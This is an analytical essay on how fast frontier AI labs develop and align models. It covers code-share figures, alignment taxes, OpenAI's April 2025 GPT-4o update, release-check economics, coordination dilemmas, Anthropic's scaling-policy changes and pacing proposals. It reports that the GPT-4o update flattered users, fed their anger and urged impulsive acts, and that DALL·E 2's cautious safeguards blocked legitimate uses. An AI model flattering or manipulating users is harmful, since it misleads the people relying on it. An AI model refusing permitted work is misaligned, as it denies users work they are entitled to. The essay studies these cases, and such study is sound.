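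Meanwhile, the work that AI can do takes less and less time. Most respondents to an earlier Anthropic staff survey said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work to Claude. The table shows how fast that has changed. The latest coding figures in the table come from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, as reported in Europa Press's *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

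| Measure at Anthropic | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by Claude | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026, over 90% in September | Anthropic; Europa Press |
| Code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times in April–June 2026 | Over 45 times in July–September | Anthropic; Europa Press |
| Share of model research and development led by Claude | None in February 2026 | 26% in August | ABC News |

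Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt, with people supervising. Claude also did large parts of the work under close human direction in about 90% of the company's research and development.

The code figures overstate the gain in useful work. If an engineer's code output is 45 times the 2024 level and Claude wrote 90% of it, the remaining 10% is still 4.5 times an engineer's whole output in 2024, which engineers are surely not typing by hand. Anthropic acknowledges that the code it doesn't credit to Claude includes automatically generated files, and that counting lines measures quantity rather than quality.

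Estimates of the effect on research are much lower. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, eight times as much code means Anthropic's researchers more than doubled their output. Others at METR disagree with this conclusion. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic didn't yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. Kwa and Anthropic could both be right, because researchers who produce twice as much still have to wait for processors and other people's decisions.

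The 26% figure also fits the formula for human-paced time. If every part of research took equally long and Claude's 26% took no time, research would run about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). If Claude's share were 90%, research would run ten times as fast, and the tenth done by people would take all the remaining time.

Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck. An engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing code in 2024 would need 45 hours a day to read today's volume as closely. People must therefore be reading much of the code less carefully or leaving it to the automated reviewer.

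Judgement may be harder to hand over to models than reading. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Across both sets, always taking the model's advice would have improved on about 42% of the researchers' choices. A model is thus a useful second opinion for someone who is stuck, but researchers don't usually know when they are about to go wrong.

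Anthropic also intends to keep people spending time on oversight, so faster models won't remove those hours. In its filing, the company warns that evidence about the pace of progress arrives late, so it might not notice a sharp acceleration until it has happened. Europa Press reports that Anthropic doesn't expect to be able to let Claude safely build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, and that it is considering rule changes to keep people in charge.

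### When alignment pays for itself

The best case in the LessWrong entry *Alignment Tax* is a tax of zero, where an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one. InstructGPT did better than that. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write and compare answers, then tested the models on prompts from customers whose requests it had left out of the training data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the contractors preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions.

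Contractors preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given examples in its prompt. On tasks that required keeping to a given text, InstructGPT invented information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had produced some.

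If the small model's advantage was equivalent to 130 times more pretraining compute, as estimated in 2023, then matching it through compute growth alone would take about three years at a fivefold annual rate. OpenAI's whole post-training pipeline took nine months, so by this measure alignment saved about four times as much time as it took.

That measure is generous because it counts only what people preferred to read. InstructGPT learned the preferences of mostly the contractors and OpenAI's researchers, and it became worse at some reading and translation tests until OpenAI adjusted the training. A careless rival would also do this training for commercial reasons, so it didn't put OpenAI three years ahead of anyone.

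Some people call this kind of work an alignment windfall, meaning an investment that should help align very powerful AI and also raises a company's profits within about a year. Training a model to follow instructions and avoid false statements fits the definition. So do tools for inspecting a model's internals, if engineers use them to find ordinary bugs. Proponents argue that companies will do such work without pressure, so researchers should look for more of it. But companies can only choose windfalls they know about, and a company that discovers a profitable method has a reason to keep it secret.

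Other alignment work brings no such return. Customers don't pay more for a model because its developer looked for hidden behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, or checked whether the model would seek power if given the chance. Refusals can even reduce sales. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives the example of DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, whose cautious safeguards blocked some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and became more widely used, though Leike warned that they differed in other ways too. The checks that best distinguish careful developers from careless ones are probably in this unprofitable group, and a negative tax on instruction-following does not offset the time they take.

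Commercial signals can also reward the wrong behaviour, because people enjoy flattery.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Thumbs-up ratings are among the cheapest and fastest human feedback to collect, and they tend to favour agreeable answers.

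OpenAI had tested the update before release. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Its safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Staff also tried the model by hand in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, though none specifically reported sycophancy.

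OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to delay the update. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call". More reviewers might not have changed the decision, because the company gave more weight to its metrics than to the reviewers it already had.

By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to reduce the problem. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly contradicted the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should act. The Model Spec has a section on avoiding sycophancy, but nobody had turned that section into a test that a release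 had to pass.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. On May 2, OpenAI announced that problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and unreliability, could now block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. It would also add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It promised to announce small updates as well. It had not announced the GPT‑4o update because it expected the effects to be subtle.

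The case is an example of a deferred time cost, meaning time that a developer saves by skipping or overruling a check but later has to spend on the problem the check could have caught. Only about three days passed between the full release and the start of the withdrawal, but users also lost the update's better features, and staff had to investigate the failure, write new tests and plan a replacement. OpenAI hasn't published how long that work took. Its two-week RL pause in August 2026 may be a larger example, if stronger isolation could have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

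Deferring alignment work can also harm people other than the developer. The hours OpenAI's engineers spent on repairs don't measure what happened to users who followed the model's advice over that weekend. A developer that expects to win a decisive race before the problem appears may ignore the later consequences entirely.

### Do checks save time on average?

One costly mistake doesn't show that checks save time, because nobody hears about the skipped checks that would have found nothing. On average, a check saves

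*p* × *q* × *r* − *c* − *f* × *w*

days per release. Here *p* is the chance that the release has a serious flaw, *q* is the chance that the check catches it, and *r* is how many more days the flaw costs after release than before. The check itself adds *c* days, and it raises a false alarm with probability *f*, which wastes *w* days.

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so one withdrawal suggests a *p* of very roughly one in six. If a two-day check would catch half of such flaws, and each would otherwise use up 30 days, the check saves an average of 2.5 days per release, for a net gain of half a day. If it also has a 10% chance of a false alarm that wastes ten days, the gain becomes a loss of half a day. All of these inputs except *p* are guesses, and small changes in them reverse whether the check saves time overall.

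To measure them, developers would have to record how many days each check held up a release, what it found, and how much staff time later repairs took, including for releases where nothing went wrong. They could also run a new check on every update without acting on the result, then see whether the updates it flagged caused more trouble than the others. Anthropic's test of its code reviewer on past incidents did part of this, but it covered only changes known to have caused problems, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

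A randomized trial would be more convincing, but there are too few major updates for one. Suppose a check cuts the rate of withdrawals from one in six to one in 12. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 240 updates with the check and 240 without. A single company releasing five updates a year would take almost a century to produce that many. Companies could pool their records, or run the trial on the much larger number of small changes that go into each update. But the GPT-4o changes had all looked fine separately, so a trial on small changes would have missed the flaw that forced the withdrawal.

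## Would shared rules remove the penalty for going slower?

A developer that stops for a month to work on safety falls behind only because its rivals keep going. If all the developers had to stop for the same month, they would finish later but in the same order. A shared rule could remove most of the competitive disadvantage of a slow alignment method, as long as it binds every serious rival and somebody can check that they comply.

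Everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down together, but a lab that slows alone risks defeat, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In the table's example, developers A and B are level, and each can release a model now or spend another month on safety. A developer gets 2 points for being a month ahead, loses 2 for being a month behind, and loses 1 for a month of missed sales. It also gets 2 points for each developer that waits, including itself, because an accident at either company would hurt both.

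| | B releases now | B waits a month |
|---|---|---|
| **A releases now** | A 0, B 0 (level) | A 4, B −1 (A a month ahead) |
| **A waits a month** | A −1, B 4 (B a month ahead) | A 3, B 3 (level, a month later) |

Whatever B does, A scores one point more by releasing now than by waiting. B faces the same choice, so both release and score 0, although each would have scored 3 if both had waited.

Not every race is like this. Let *v* be the value of a month's lead, *c* the cost of a month's missed sales, and *g* the safety benefit that each developer gets when either one waits. Waiting changes a developer's own score by *g* − *c* − *v*, and waiting together beats releasing together if 2*g* > *c*. The dilemma therefore exists when

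*c*/2 < *g* < *c* + *v*

In the example, that means any *g* between 0.5 and 3. A developer that put *g* above 3 would wait even if its rival didn't, and two developers that put it below 0.5 wouldn't want to wait even if both did. People who disagree about the next model's danger are disagreeing about *g*, so they may not agree that there is a dilemma.

If all the companies wait together, development is still delayed, and this affects other people as well as the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

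### Why an equal wait is hard to arrange

Breaking the rule gains a developer 1 point in this example, so a penalty above 1 point would deter it if inspectors caught every violation. If they caught one in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 10 points, the value of a five-month lead.

A rule about release dates is easy to enforce because anyone can see a release. A hold on training and experiments inside a company does more to slow the next model, but that work is much harder to observe. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators employee-like access to verify its commitments. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. But rivals must also be able to rely on what evaluators publish, and in METR's October assessment, Anthropic redacted most of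 the evidence that METR found most informative.

Two developers can also obey the same rule and lose different amounts of time. Suppose each must pass the same safety test before release, and A needs one month of work while B needs three. B falls two months behind A. Such a rule rewards developers for finding faster alignment methods, but also for lobbying for an easier test.

A fixed minimum wait treats developers more equally. If the rule requires *m* days between the end of pretraining and release, and a careful developer needs *t* days for alignment, it falls behind a careless rival by only

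max(0, *t* − *m*)

days. Earlier, the compute-heavy method added 10 days and the feedback-heavy method added 85. Under a 60-day minimum, the first would cost nothing in the race and the second would cost 25 days. Under a 90-day minimum, neither would cost anything. This works only if the clock starts at the end of pretraining. If it starts when the finished model is ready, both developers wait 60 days on top of whatever they have already done, and the careful one is still 10 or 85 days behind.

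If every developer waits equally long, their order also stays the same, which benefits whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Amodei could still be right about the risk, but a developer that is behind has less reason to accept a rule that keeps it behind.

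### Promises that came to depend on rivals

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The policy had an exception from the start, and Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* how it broadened. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that in that case it would also make the case for regulation to the US government.

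OpenAI adopted a similar exception in April 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" abilities in biology, chemistry or hacking. For "Critical" abilities, it requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified adequate safeguards. One Critical threshold concerns development speed, and AI reaches it by letting OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row.

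The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Because both companies have exceptions like this, one careless release by a third company could lead both to loosen their promises. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the exception may have changed since.

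Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped the unilateral pause. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation hadn't yet arisen.

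An appendix on competitors lists the conditions under which Anthropic still promises to act. Two of them involve a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines for now as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has a highly capable model or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
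| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

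These conditions don't cover a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic can't claim a clear lead if a competitor is a week behind, which was the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic on one index in June. If that competitor also can't show that its risks are contained, the second condition fails too. The appendix then doesn't require Anthropic to delay, although the pressure to cut corners is greatest in this kind of race.

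It is also hard to tell when the conditions apply. METR's October estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was close to the threshold for "highly capable", but it was very uncertain and used a different baseline. Anthropic expects to often lack the information to know whether a condition holds.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't have similar ones. Now it begins with weaker commitments and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, because it can now proceed under the weaker commitments, whereas the old policy would have required it to keep the strong safeguards.

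Anthropic had updated the policy three more times by May 26, 2026. According to the version history from Anthropic (2026), version 3.1 clarified that the company can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, and that the doubling in the threshold refers to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. The other two updates mainly changed outside review and the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. None of Anthropic's summaries lists a change to the conditions for delay.

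### Was dropping the pause reasonable?

Critics have a good case that the old promise was useful even if Anthropic would never have kept it. Breaking a public promise to pause attracts scrutiny and perhaps regulators, while keeping one is a credible signal that the danger is real, because the company has to give something up. Publishing a report that the risk is unacceptable and then justifying deployment anyway won't have the same effect. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without adding transparency measures like Anthropic's. They think Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation if collective action is really the problem.

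But the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company wouldn't follow. They had already thought a pause was unlikely. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, including some models that only its staff use.

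Anthropic (2026) said it also made the change because thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous in practice. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A rule to stop at a certain capability has the same problem whether one company adopts it or all of them do.

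Anthropic announced a unilateral slowdown nine months after arguing that it couldn't commit to one, as Lotz (2026) reported on November 30 in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic will delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*.

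At fivefold annual growth, compute increases by about 20% in six weeks. Anthropic's real loss from the delay should be smaller, since it can train on newer chips when it starts. Its share price rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests investors didn't see the delay as a disaster. If Karpf was right that Anthropic was ahead, it may have given up some of its lead without losing first place. A company in second place might find a six-week delay much harder to accept.

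### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that society may need the option to gain time, but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own.

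The statement doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to slow down later but didn't want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The statement had 1,324 signatories by August 2 (Willison, 2026).

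Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an early count of 546 signatures from Anthropic (about 10% of its employees), 350 from OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 from Google and DeepMind (about 2%). xAI was conspicuously missing. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, which matters more for a future agreement than the percentages, because employees can't bind their employers.

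Mowshowitz supported the statement and thought so many senior people could sign it because its request was narrow. Soares, also quoted there, thought it was "softpedaling" the danger. In his view, if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. Both criticisms of the industry's position, that it moves too slowly towards restraint and that it would let companies regulate themselves, raise the question of who would make the rules.

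*Coordinated Pausing* had already proposed a scheme for developers to pause jointly, based on tests for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But competitors who agree to hold back products may break antitrust law. Geoff Penington of OpenAI raised that problem when he signed the 2026 statement, and Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

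### A limit instead of a wait

On November 30, the same day as Anthropic's announcement, Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of shared rule. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, labs would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. OpenAI presented the proposal as a starting point and didn't give a threshold or name anyone to enforce one.

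A capability limit would affect a race differently from a wait. Suppose A is six months ahead of B, and both have to stop at the same level. B catches up if the limit stays in place for six months after A reaches it. A slow alignment method would then do A no extra harm, because A couldn't have used the time to get further ahead, but A would lose its lead anyway. This gives leaders a reason to prefer equal waits and followers a reason to prefer limits.

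If each developer could instead move up as soon as its own safeguards were ready, the advantage would go to the first one to finish its safety work, or to persuade the enforcer that it had. OpenAI's proposal has no threshold or enforcer, so nobody can tell which of these races it would create.

### What the law requires

Existing laws mostly require documents. According to Anthropic's announcement, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act require developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Williams and Freund add that SB 53 requires quarterly risk reports and that the EU's code calls for safety and security reports. Neither account mentions a minimum testing period or a compulsory wait before release. A developer can usually write a report while it tests, so a reporting duty needn't delay release.

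The closest thing to a minimum evaluation time is the EU code's guidance that 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The guidance doesn't force developers to wait that long before launch, since Apollo had only three days with GPT-6 Astra.

In a letter that month, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the labs to coordinate on pacing development. They thought coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Their request suggests that their own laws did not already control the pace.

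The US government has imposed delays case by case. The staggered launch of GPT-5.6 was one example, and Nolan reported that Anthropic also suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. These holds had few published rules and affected companies at different times. Such delays can change which company leads, which a common rule is supposed to prevent.

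*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation to include a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. According to Parekh, Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one, several times longer than Anthropic's voluntary 14 days. If every generation depended on the one before it, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six, however fast the AI systems worked. Developers could use the wait for alignment and testing, so this rule comes close to the fixed minimum that would let them use a slow method without falling behind.

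### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement would give the leading companies much more time for safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic had hardly any lead over each other, but they were perhaps four to eight months ahead of the best open-weight models. If the leading closed developers waited together, each could spend several weeks on safety without falling behind the others or losing its lead over the open-weight developers.

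Repeated waits would use up that lead. If a rule delayed research by two months per generation, with two generations a year, developers outside the agreement who kept their pace would gain four months a year. A lead of four to eight months would then last one to two years. If the outsiders slowed by half as much as the leaders, it would last two to four years. These figures probably overstate the effect of Amodei's speed limit, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

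Developers not bound by the rules would also slow down if they rely on copying the leaders, so a shared delay is most dangerous when one of them has its own research and enough chips. According to Willison, Anthropic has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), which would make copying harder. Anthropic has also said that it never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

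How much this matters depends on how long alignment takes. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That is longer than the measured lead, so rules that covered only American companies probably couldn't provide the extra time unless developers elsewhere also slowed down. His plan includes export controls on chips and an attempt to coordinate with China, but he rejects a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

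Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic rules may still be good. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, Lifland would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing, so its pace would again depend on a rival outside the rules.
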